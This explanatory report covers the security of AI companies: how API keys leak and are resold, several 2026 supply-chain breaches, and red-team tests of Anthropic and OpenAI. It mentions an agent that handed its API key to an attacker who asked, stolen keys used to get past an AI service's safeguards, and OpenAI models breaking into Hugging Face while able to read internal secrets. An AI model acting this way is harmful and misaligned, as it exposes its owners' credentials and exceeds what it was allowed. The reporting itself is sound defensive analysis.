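American officials and their supporters often call distillation theft. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, attributing part of China's progress to "theft via distillation". Critics answer that AI companies trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defended distillation as an important principle of open-source AI. The critics may be right that the companies are hypocritical, but that doesn't affect whether the accounts were fraudulent.

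Whether "theft" is the right word depends on the part of the campaign. Paying with a stolen card or using another company's API key is theft or fraud, whatever the user does with the answers. Extracting reasoning that the provider has hidden resembles taking a trade secret, though a court might disagree. Training on answers that a customer openly paid for is mainly a breach of contract, since the provider chose to send those answers and still has its model. In its February announcement, Anthropic described the campaigns as violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

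A company that buys old transcripts from a data vendor may never have opened an account or accepted the provider's terms, so the provider would have trouble showing that the company breached them.

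## How do developers' keys and other credentials leak, and what protects them?

Some of the proxy services that gave distillers access to Claude used API keys stolen from real customers. Many keys are exposed because programmers publish them by accident, malicious software collects them from developers' machines, and some suppliers store the keys of thousands of companies in one place. No company can prevent every leak, so the damage depends largely on what a stolen credential gives access to and how soon it stops working.

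### Why a stolen key works

An API key works for whoever holds it, because the provider usually checks only that the key is valid before running the model and billing the customer's account. A thief in another country can use a stolen key unless the customer has restricted it to certain network addresses.

Suppose a company has a program that summarizes customer complaints every night. The company could give the program either of these credentials:

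| | Permanent, unrestricted key | 15-minute token for one task |
|---|---|---|
| What it opens | Every model, file and setting on the account | One model, and that night's complaints |
| How long it works | Until somebody revokes it | 15 minutes |
| How much it can spend | As much as the account allows | $20 |
| What a thief can do with it the next day | Everything the company can | Nothing |

A thief who steals the token in its first minute still has 14 minutes to read that night's complaints. A thief who controls the machine the program runs on can keep requesting new tokens, as the program does.

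A key can also become more powerful after a developer publishes it. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) describes thousands of public Google Cloud keys that normally just identified a project for billing. Once a project's owner switched on Gemini, Google's AI model, the same key could give access to Gemini and private data. A developer could therefore publish a key that was harmless at the time and be exposed later without changing any code.

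### Counting the leaks

GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans the code that programmers publish on GitHub. In its 2026 report, it counted 28.65 million new secrets (credentials typed directly into code) published there in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, rose faster, by 43 percent to about 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

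Leaks of credentials for AI services grew much faster, by 81 percent to 1,275,105, though they still made up less than 5 percent of the total. They included 113,000 keys for DeepSeek's models. GitGuardian also searched configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, and found 24,008 different secrets. It confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Many of the people who exposed these secrets were following popular setup guides, which often tell users to put the key directly into the file.

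Of the public commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 3.2 percent leaked secrets, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits. This doesn't show that the agent caused the extra leaks, since its users may be less experienced or may write more programs that need keys. GitGuardian itself warns against blaming the gap on the tool alone, because a person decides what to publish.

ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* describes a 2025 study by the security company Wiz, which examined the GitHub users among Forbes magazine's list of 50 leading AI companies. Wiz found verified leaked secrets from 65 percent of them, many in places that a simple search would miss, such as deleted copies of projects. One deleted copy contained tokens that gave access to about a thousand private models on Hugging Face. Small companies had leaks too, including one with 14 listed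 members and no public projects, while another company with 28 members and 60 projects had none.

GitGuardian and Wiz both sell scanning, so they benefit from alarming numbers. Their numbers may still be accurate, but they don't show how many of the leaked secrets thieves found or used, or what most of them gave access to. GitGuardian counts a student's expired test key the same as a key to a company's model storage, and Wiz's study counts a company with one minor leak the same as one with a hundred serious ones.

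The totals could also be too low. GitGuardian says teams that look only at secrets they can automatically confirm as working miss 46 percent of the critical ones, so the 21,891 unconfirmed MCP secrets may not be harmless. According to GitGuardian, private repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and 28 percent of incidents begin entirely outside code, such as when somebody pastes a password into Slack during an urgent repair.

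### Published code and poisoned packages

The simplest leak happens when a programmer pastes a key into a file to get something working and then publishes the file. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an xAI employee did this with a key that gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. Some of the models' names suggested that xAI had trained them on data from SpaceX or Tesla. Anyone with the key could query these models, which could have revealed some of that data, but this is less serious than copying the weights.

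Someone who steals a programmer's GitHub credentials can also change other people's software. From 10 November 2026, an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to insert a credential-stealing program into tens of thousands of code repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). The program ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent the attacker cloud credentials and other secrets, any of which could enable another attack.

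One theft of credentials can lead to others, as in the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a package, ready-made code that programmers build into their own software, and it connects programs to many AI models. Its users therefore often keep keys for several providers alongside it. Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026) traces the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which had first stolen credentials from the makers of Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. The makers noticed and replaced their credentials, but they missed some. TeamPCP used those to release an infected version of Trivy that collected more credentials, and the group eventually reached LiteLLM.

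The infected versions of LiteLLM were online for 40 minutes. In that time, according to the security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock, the attackers took secrets from 434,000 pipelines, the automated jobs that test and release software. Pipelines commonly download packages automatically, so nobody had to open an attachment or click a link. The researchers estimate that the stolen data could give access to systems at more than 2,500 organizations. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, confirmed with several affected organizations that the data was real.

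### Talking people and agents out of their keys

Some thieves trick people into handing over their credentials. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that set up a fake website for joining a community of AI users. Visitors pasted in data containing an active access token, which let the group into their accounts without a password or second proof of identity. A breach can also help thieves find people to trick. In November 2025, intruders at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier to OpenAI, took the names and email addresses of people who used OpenAI's API. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reports that they got no passwords, but a list of people who probably hold API keys is useful to anyone writing fraudulent emails.

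An AI agent can also give away a key. This happened to METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models (METR, 2026). In March 2026 one of its researchers ran agents on a personal rented server, behind a Google login. An AI model had written much of the control panel's code, and a flaw in that code silently turned the login off. An attacker found the panel and asked an agent for its API key, which the agent provided.

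The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR didn't notice because it often runs huge tests itself and was used to strange error messages. The AI company had given it the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key. As far as METR could tell, it lost no secrets. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to the unreleased models or confidential information that METR also handles.

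Coding agents give thieves more places to look for credentials, because they work on machines full of them and often have permission to read them. In late 2025 a malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through software packages and published what it stole on GitHub. GitGuardian examined the data from 6,943 infected machines and found 33,185 different secrets. Most of the machines ran automated jobs, and the rest were people's own computers. Google has since seen thieves search the configuration files of AI coding tools, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Google also describes an attacker who used AI agents to plan, build and run a theft of thousands of credentials in under six hours.

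### Suppliers that hold everyone's keys

A company that hosts other companies' programs usually stores the keys those programs need. It commonly keeps them as environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. An intruder who can read those variables gets many customers' keys in one break-in.

In April 2026, an attacker reached some customers' environment variables at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. The attacker started at an AI company called Context.ai and used it to get into a Vercel employee's Google account, which led to the variables (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Customers could protect a variable by marking it as sensitive, but unmarked ones were readable (Trend Micro, 2026). Braintrust, which also stores customers' AI keys, had a breach too. It confirmed that one customer was affected, and three others reported suspicious jumps in AI use, according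 to Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*.

Such breaches became much more frequent in autumn 2026. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that disclosed security incidents between October and early November. Many attackers were after environment variables. Wiz found no single flaw behind the incidents and too little evidence to blame them all on one group. Two of the platforms were Northflank, which told customers to assume every stored key was compromised, and Zeabur, which decided to close down.

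### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October that somebody had used its internal credentials to read environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts. According to Infobae, the company said in its first bulletin that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed models, training data or customers' queries.

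That proved too optimistic. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators attributed the break-in to a well-known criminal group that had stolen billing information and secrets. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, adds that in some cases the group had also accessed confidential data, datasets and partly built AI models.

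On 23 October, while Fireworks was still dealing with this, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. A day later they used the provider to reach those machines and ran their own program there, which exposed more customer data. Bloomberg's sources said tens of thousands of files were stolen. Inc. Russia lists model weights among the data that Fireworks said was compromised, while Greig mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data". It is unclear whose models these were or whether the thieves got complete copies. If the models included customers' private fine-tunes, those customers lost weights they could not have protected themselves.

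The effect on customers depended on what each had sent to Fireworks. Uber told nearly 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken personal data such as their names, addresses and driving licence numbers. Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, had used Fireworks to analyse how people used its AI features. When Notion learned of the breach on 2 November, it believed only artificial test data was involved. It cut its connection to Fireworks the next morning, but six days passed before it had a confirmed list of the stolen data, which included real conversations. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that fewer than 1 percent of workspaces were affected. The records did not include users' names but contained whatever they had typed, including any passwords or keys.

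The coding-tool company Cursor had a worse time, because its data contained credentials for other systems. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* describe the chain of events:

1. The attacker got a key that Cursor had given to Fireworks. It could only read one storage area that the companies used to share data.
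2. The storage area held records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025. A few of these contained working credentials.
3. The credentials opened some of Cursor's business software, including customer-support records, where the attacker found credentials that customers had sent to the support staff.
4. Cursor noticed, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials. But the attacker already had one that could publish software in Cursor's marketplace for extensions (add-ons to its program).
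5. On 29 October the attacker used it to offer altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to users' machines.

The altered extension was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. It probably did less harm than the attacker had hoped. Cursor believes a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the security company Phorion independently found a mistake that often stopped the remote access from working on Macs. But Phorion warned that the mistake did not protect Mac users who had already switched on remote login. The extension also sent the attacker the names of up to 40 likely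 credentials on each machine, but not the credentials themselves. The names would have shown the attacker which machines were worth returning to.

Cursor had rightly given Fireworks a key with read-only access to a single storage area. That restriction would have contained the theft if the area had held only harmless data. To know what a key can do, a company therefore has to check the data the key opens, including any further credentials in it.

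### The market for stolen AI access

Criminals used to mine cryptocurrency on hacked cloud accounts. Now many prefer to run AI models at the victim's expense or sell that access to others. The industry calls this LLMjacking. In 2026 Google's incident responders dealt with cases in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to Help Net Security's account of Google's findings, charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and reached up to $1 million before some victims cut off the thieves.

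Some groups now specialize in breaking into companies, while others run services that pool stolen keys and sell subscriptions. One service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the best models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One supplier of stolen keys to the service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving a single victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to make that much, so the victim can lose far more than the thief earns. The service has regular outages, probably because victims discover the theft and revoke their keys.

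Jamie Collier, a threat analyst at Google, said that his team saw only a few such incidents at the start of 2026 but now sees a real ecosystem. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* quotes him as saying that criminals pay little for an individual's AI account but will pay for a company's. Google found that the average advertised price of AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled during the year, though advertised prices may differ from what buyers paid.

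According to Infobae, Wiz followed two stolen keys from theft to use. Somebody tested each key within 30 minutes with a single request, too small to attract attention. One key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked, and on the fourth day the thieves made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The other key turned up after a week with an apparent reseller, who made 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, over a million of them successfully. At list prices, the calls probably cost the two victims over $100,000 in total. Both companies had several days in which revoking the key would have prevented nearly all of that cost.

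Small customers can be hit just as suddenly. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* describes developers whose Gemini bill, normally $180 a month, reached $82,000 in 48 hours after their API key was stolen. They still didn't know how the key had leaked. Companies that don't use AI can also be billed for it. In several of Google's cases, thieves used a stolen cloud credential to turn on AI services that the victim had left off.

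People buy stolen keys for more than cheap answers. In a December 2024 lawsuit, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen keys to get around the safeguards on its AI service and produce harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. The group also sold access to others. The provider's records link such requests to the customer whose key was stolen, so the thief gets anonymity as well as free use. Distillers can benefit in the same way. OpenCode, a coding tool that stored users' keys for several AI providers, described the theft of those keys in October 2026 as a large-scale distillation attack, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Users reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000.

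### Why deleting a leaked key isn't enough

Git, the system behind GitHub, keeps earlier versions of every file so that programmers can undo mistakes. Suppose a programmer publishes a key on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday. The current file no longer contains the key, but anyone can open Monday's version and read it. Even if the programmer also erases the history, other people may already have copied the project, and a thief's scanner may have saved the key within minutes.

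Copies also spread inside a company. On the machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, GitGuardian found 294,842 occurrences of the 33,185 secrets, about nine for each. Someone who removes a secret from one file has probably missed copies in several others. The only reliable remedy is to revoke the key with the service that issued it, which stops every copy from working.

Companies often don't revoke leaked credentials. GitGuardian retested a set that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and found that nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025 and more than 64 percent in January 2026. The small drop over that last year suggests that if a company doesn't revoke a leaked key early, it probably never will. These figures cover many kinds of credentials, so keys for AI services may be revoked more or less often.

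The xAI case shows that a warning can have no effect. GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. The team told it to report the leak through a separate programme for outside researchers. A few hours later, the project had disappeared from GitHub. In Wiz's study, about half of its warnings got no answer or didn't reach the affected company.

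A company may wrongly believe it has replaced its stolen secrets. After the LiteLLM attack, a large American technology company told Beaumont that it had changed all of its stolen secrets long before. He checked and found that nearly all of them still worked. Replacing a key can be difficult because a company may not know which programs depend on it, and revoking it too early could shut down a service that customers are using. The usual solution is to create a second key, move every program to it, and then revoke the old one. Until the company completes that last step, a thief who has the old key can still use it.

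The delay matters because thieves may not use stolen credentials right away. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* reports that some credentials stolen in TeamPCP's attacks were in use within hours, but others from May turned up weeks later, probably with different groups. Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* quotes CloudSEK as saying that infected packages can disappear within minutes while the stolen credentials keep working for months.

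### Keeping keys out of code

A secret manager stores credentials in encrypted form and gives each one to approved programs when they need it, so programmers no longer have to type keys into code. Publishing the code then reveals only the secret's name. The company can also replace a key in one place instead of searching for every copy. But the program still has to hold the readable key while it runs, which is where the malicious version of LiteLLM took secrets from. The manager is also an attractive target, as are the platforms that store environment variables.

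Push-time scanning checks code when a programmer tries to upload it and stops the upload if it finds text that resembles a known kind of key. This is far better than finding the key afterwards, when outsiders may already have seen it. Scanning works well for keys with a distinctive beginning, but it can miss ordinary passwords because they look like any other word. New AI companies may also use key formats that scanners don't recognize, so Wiz advises them to share their formats with scanning companies early. Programmers can often override the warning, and the scanner doesn't catch keys that somebody pastes into a chat.

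If a key gets published, the scanner can notify the service that issued it, and the service can revoke it automatically. This would have ended the xAI leak in minutes instead of two months. But revoking a key breaks any program that depends on it, which is a problem if the alarm is false or comes at a bad time. A provider may therefore prefer to warn the customer first. That seems the wrong choice for a key on a public website, because thieves' scanners can find the key before the customer reads the warning.

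### Credentials that expire

Workload identity avoids permanent keys altogether. The cloud platform already knows which program it has started on which machine, so it can vouch for the program, which then doesn't need a stored secret. For the nightly summaries, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The platform gives the program a signed statement of its identity.
2. The program sends the statement to a token service.
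3. The service checks the signature and looks up what this program may do.
4. It issues a token that works for 15 minutes and only for that task.
5. If the job takes longer, the program asks for another.

In both cases that Wiz traced, the first test came within half an hour and the heavy use came days later, so a 15-minute token would have been useless to the resellers. Thieves could adapt by using tokens the moment they steal them, but they would then have to keep their access to the machine, where the victim is more likely to notice them. The method works only if the service on the other end accepts such statements, so a company that uses many outside tools will probably still have some permanent keys, and those need the most attention.

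Narrow scopes apply least privilege to credentials and limit the damage a thief can do while a stolen credential still works. They kept METR's loss to credits. Many companies instead give developers broad permissions. An executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks told Business Standard that developer accounts can have high spending limits and permission to create new keys and start new models, because employers want developers to experiment. A thief with permission to create keys can make a spare that still works after the company revokes the original. Permission to use a model should therefore be separate from permission to create keys, even for people who occasionally need both.

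A key's scope has to match the harm it is meant to prevent. One of the keys Wiz followed had restrictions, yet more than a million of the thieves' calls succeeded. A spending cap limits this kind of theft more directly. If the developers with the $82,000 Gemini bill had set a cap of $50 a day, two days of abuse would have cost them about $100. METR lost nearly $29,000 a day, and a cap of $1,000 a day would have reduced the total to about $21,000. But METR's own tests can be expensive, so a cap that low might have stopped its work. After the theft, METR added spending alerts where it could. An alert doesn't interrupt legitimate work, but somebody has to read it and act, perhaps outside working hours. Neither caps nor alerts protect data, since a thief can read a company's most sensitive file for less than a cent.

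Passkeys protect sign-ins by people, not by programs. The user's phone, computer or security key holds a separate private key for each website and uses it to sign a fresh challenge from the site at every sign-in. The device uses that key only for the web address where the user registered, so a convincing copy of the site at another address gets no usable signature. The user has no password to type into the wrong page, and a thief who breaks into the website finds only the matching public keys.

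The protection ends once the person has signed in. The website then gives their browser a session token so they don't have to sign in again for every click, and anyone who copies that token can usually use it as they would an API key. The fake community website that Google described collected an active token of this general kind, and a passkey wouldn't have protected a visitor who pasted the token in. Short sessions give a thief less time to use a stolen token, and some systems tie the token to a key on the user's device, so a copy doesn't work elsewhere. Malicious software on that device can still act as the user until the session ends.

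## What have tests, reviews and breaches shown about AI companies' defences?

Outsiders can judge how well an AI company guards its weights and keys only from the reviews, tests and break-ins that become public. In 2026 one group of testers reached OpenAI's internal code in less than three days, and another reached Anthropic's internal chats in less than 12 hours. In December the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's closed weights, but a state that had stolen them would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

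### What each kind of evidence can show

In a paid audit, an outside firm checks a company's controls against a list of requirements. The auditors can read designs and question staff, so they may find in a week what would take an attacker months. But the company usually decides which systems they examine and whether anyone else sees the results.

A company that assesses itself knows more about its systems than outside reviewers do, but it also has a stronger interest in a good result. Outside reviewers can partly correct for this if they see the unpublished evidence. METR did such a review of one chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The chapter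 wasn't about weight security, but the finding is a reason to want outside review of the chapters that are. According to the policy change log kept by Anthropic (2026), in April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, the authority to request outside reviews of these reports.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report. A confirmed report proves that a flaw existed, but a month without reports could mean either that the system is secure or that no skilled researcher was looking. The public may not hear about the flaws that are reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the three companies paid people who found flaws in their AI agents but didn't publish a warning or an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Customers still running an old version had no easy way to find out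 that it was unsafe.

A red team has a goal, such as copying the weights, and can combine several small flaws to reach it. If it succeeds, the company knows that at least one route exists. Failure is harder to interpret, because an attacker who succeeds one time in four still has about a 6 percent chance of failing ten times in a row (0.75¹⁰). Thirty failures in a row would make that success rate very unlikely, but an attacker who succeeds one time in ten would still fail 30 times in a row about 4 percent of the time. These figures assume independent attempts, and a team that tries the same approach 30 times learns little more than it did the first time.

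A breach shows what intruders can do when no rules limit which systems they attack or when they stop. The public learns only of breaches that the victim noticed and somebody disclosed. A company that starts watching its systems more closely may therefore report more breaches even as it becomes safer.

### Twelve hours inside Anthropic's business software

The best-known test of 2026 began as a submission to Anthropic's bug-bounty program, which pays outside researchers for flaws they find in the company's systems. The submission came from Cathedral, a security start-up founded a few months earlier by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

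According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers first spent a few days trying to break in and failed. Anthropic says they were attacking its own software at that stage. Cathedral then set AI agents to work on third-party software that Anthropic uses for sales, personnel and administration. In less than 12 hours, the agents found flaws in that software and a way through it into Anthropic's internal data.

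They reached transcripts of meetings, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which employees discussed the company's most advanced models. Inc. Russia reports that Cathedral told Anthropic in early October and also told the makers of the software, whose names remain secret for security reasons. The Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report, made the test public on 26 October.

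Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. These held contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. The company said Cathedral did not reach its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic switched off the affected services until their makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. It found no sign that anyone else had exploited those flaws.

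Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. This is partly reassuring, but "some" implies that other activity went unnoticed. It is also unclear whether "the same day" means the day of the first alert or the day of Cathedral's report. If it was the day of the report, the alerts hadn't stopped anything. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) makes a similar point, that detecting an intruder doesn't necessarily stop one, since Cathedral still had time to read salaries and transcripts.

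Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the test's consequences for national security and broke the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. If Anthropic is right about the missing disclosures, it can't use Cathedral's account to establish what the agents left alone and has to rely on its own logs. Those logs may well be complete, because a log can record activity that never set off an alarm, but outsiders haven't seen them.

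Cathedral has a commercial reason to make the test sound alarming, because it sells AI-based security to companies and to the US government. Inc. Russia reports that Cathedral has raised $160 million, has a valuation of $1.4 billion from investors and recently signed contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic has reasons to play the test down, including a planned stock market listing. But it confirmed the break-in against its own interest, so the basic facts are fairly secure and the dispute is mainly about how to interpret them.

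An unnamed senior Trump administration official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. The official wasn't neutral either, since the administration works with Cathedral and, as RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* notes, the Pentagon had been in a long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. TechRadar objects to the "bunch of kids" description of Cathedral, whose founders include a former chief data officer of the Pentagon. The official's conclusion about China is still reasonable, because a state can hire people at least as capable and give them more than 12 hours.

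The AI agents' contribution is less clear. Cathedral changed two things at once, replacing people with agents and Anthropic's own software with other companies'. The human researchers might also have succeeded with the second change alone. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* notes that the public accounts lack the technical detail to show how much of the attack the agents carried out without human help.

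### Could Anthropic have prevented it?

Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, told TechRadar that a company's security is limited by the weakest supplier it connects to, and that no amount of engineering inside the company changes this. He is right that Anthropic can't repair software it doesn't control, and the Fireworks breaches showed how much customers can lose through a supplier. But a company can decide what each supplier's software may open. An intruder who takes over a program for scheduling job interviews gets only a calendar if that is all the program can read, but may also get the company's chats if somebody has connected the program to Slack.

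Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings at the Post's request. He called them significant and said connecting outside applications to internal systems is a serious problem for every company. He also thought Anthropic could have done much better. His criticism carries more weight than Cathedral's own account because he doesn't work for Cathedral.

Another security specialist, Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, praised Anthropic's response but said the real measure would be independent verification that the routes are closed. Anthropic brought the services back after their makers confirmed the repairs. That confirmation is useful, but a new test by someone else would be better evidence, because a supplier that missed a flaw once can also miss a second way to exploit it.

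### How far were the intruders from the weights?

Infobae argues that every AI laboratory guards its models closely but runs the business side, including salaries, subscriptions and Slack chats, with the same tools as any other company, and that intruders get in through the business side. On this view, the incidents of 2026 reached the defences around the models but did not get through them.

The first half of this argument fits the Cathedral test well, but the second half goes too far. A test can show that the defences around the weights held only if someone tried to reach the weights. Cathedral says it limited its access on purpose, and a bounty hunter who has already found something worth reporting has little reason to go on. Anthropic's statement that nobody reached the weights therefore describes the outcome of the test, but doesn't show that an intruder who wanted them would have failed.

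Some valuable information is also outside these defences. For example, messages about unreleased models can contain know-how. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had objected to running such a project from a private company's Slack.

A test of OpenAI in July got closer to the systems that produce models. Infobae reports that three researchers from Hacktron AI started at OpenAI's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They spent under $3,000 on AI services, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. The work took at most nine person-days, which is well within the means of a lone professional, RAND's second-lowest class of attacker. The three may be unusually skilled, and they took code, not weights. Still, RAND's later study treats code as a source of algorithmic insights, and by that standard a small operation got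 deep into OpenAI's systems.

The reward was also small compared with what the access might have been worth to a competitor. Honest researchers accept such rewards partly for the recognition, but a dishonest one could look for a buyer who pays more.

The July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face also exposed weaknesses inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the models could read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that security controls must be robust and independent of one another. Models that OpenAI was testing could read these secrets, which is evidence against the idea that the business side has ordinary security while the development side is far more secure. The number of secrets doesn't show what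 they gave access to.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's close reading of Anthropic's report, describes an April 2026 incident in which contractors at companies that Anthropic pays to label data exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic blocked the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had already had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They could send it questions but not copy it, and Anthropic says they accessed no weights or customer data.

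This incident shows why a fast response can be a misleading measure of security. The ninety-minute response was quick, but that time was counted from when Anthropic found out. In two weeks, a thief with access to weight storage, rather than to a model's answers, could have copied a terabyte at about 70 gigabytes a day.

### Ratings at or just below SL3

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3 on RAND's five-level scale. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' summary in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report independently, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

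Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, supported the rating on the record. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered far below the level needed to withstand a state like China. She is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*.

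Rosen's statement makes the report more credible, because she put her name to it and knows the subject. But she may have drawn on the same assessments, so her statement isn't necessarily separate evidence. The published summaries leave out who did the assessments, when they did them, and which data centers and models they examined. The choice of data center matters because a company can be close to SL3 in the building where it trains models and well below it in a rented one where it serves customers.

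"Just below" is also hard to interpret. A company that lacks five of RAND's 262 controls for SL3 might be missing some paperwork or the control that stops an employee from copying the weights. The risk depends on which route remains open, and the rating doesn't identify it.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta writes that the rating suggests the two companies can deter criminals and other non-state attackers, but perhaps not states. This is right for a company at SL3 but slightly too generous for one below it, which may still be vulnerable to some criminal syndicates.

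Neither company disputed the rating in the replies to the newspaper that Proto Thema reports. Anthropic said that countering advanced states required more investment and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which government and industry had to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. These replies don't confirm the rating, but a company recently assessed at SL4 would have had an obvious reason to mention it.

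Rosen said that going further would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and limiting employees' access, all of which would slow the work of improving models. She wants the government to help by sharing specialized expertise and classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

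These views are compatible because they apply mainly to different security levels. RAND designed its SL3 controls so that a company could introduce them within six to twelve months, and none of them depends on classified information, though defence against a top-priority state operation might. Neuberger's criticism is therefore strongest where companies fall short of SL3. Rosen's call for help matters more for the levels above SL3, where companies don't know which attacks to expect.

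The rating attracted attention because the companies had just announced discoveries in cryptography. According to World Journal's account of the Financial Times report, the NSA warned that an adversary who obtained those discoveries, by theft or through its own research, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. But RAND's scale mainly measures how well a company protects its weights, and a mathematical discovery can fit in a short document. A company could reach SL3 and still lose such a document through a chat or a meeting transcript. The Cathedral test is more relevant to that kind of loss, although nobody has suggested that Cathedral saw the discoveries.

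### What Anthropic says about its own limits

Anthropic had already published a similar assessment of itself. In the risk report it released on 14 August 2026, the company said its ASL-3 protections were meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new combinations of previously unknown flaws. It added that no leading AI developer, including Anthropic, could currently stop the last two groups.

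Anthropic promises to stop criminals but not "sophisticated" insiders, a group that includes anyone who can get access to systems that process weights. The exclusion therefore covers the employees best placed to copy a model. RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, so Anthropic's promise falls short of it. This supports the Financial Times report, in which two anonymous sources placed the company below SL3. However, the assessors may have relied partly on Anthropic's own statements, and the company may protect the weights better than it promises.

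Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security promise shortly before the promise took effect. Its policy had originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, along with any insider whom a state had compromised. It introduced the ASL-3 protections later that month and said that their first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". The change made the promise more accurate, which is better than leaving in place one the company couldn't keep, but it also meant that Anthropic met its standard partly by lowering it.

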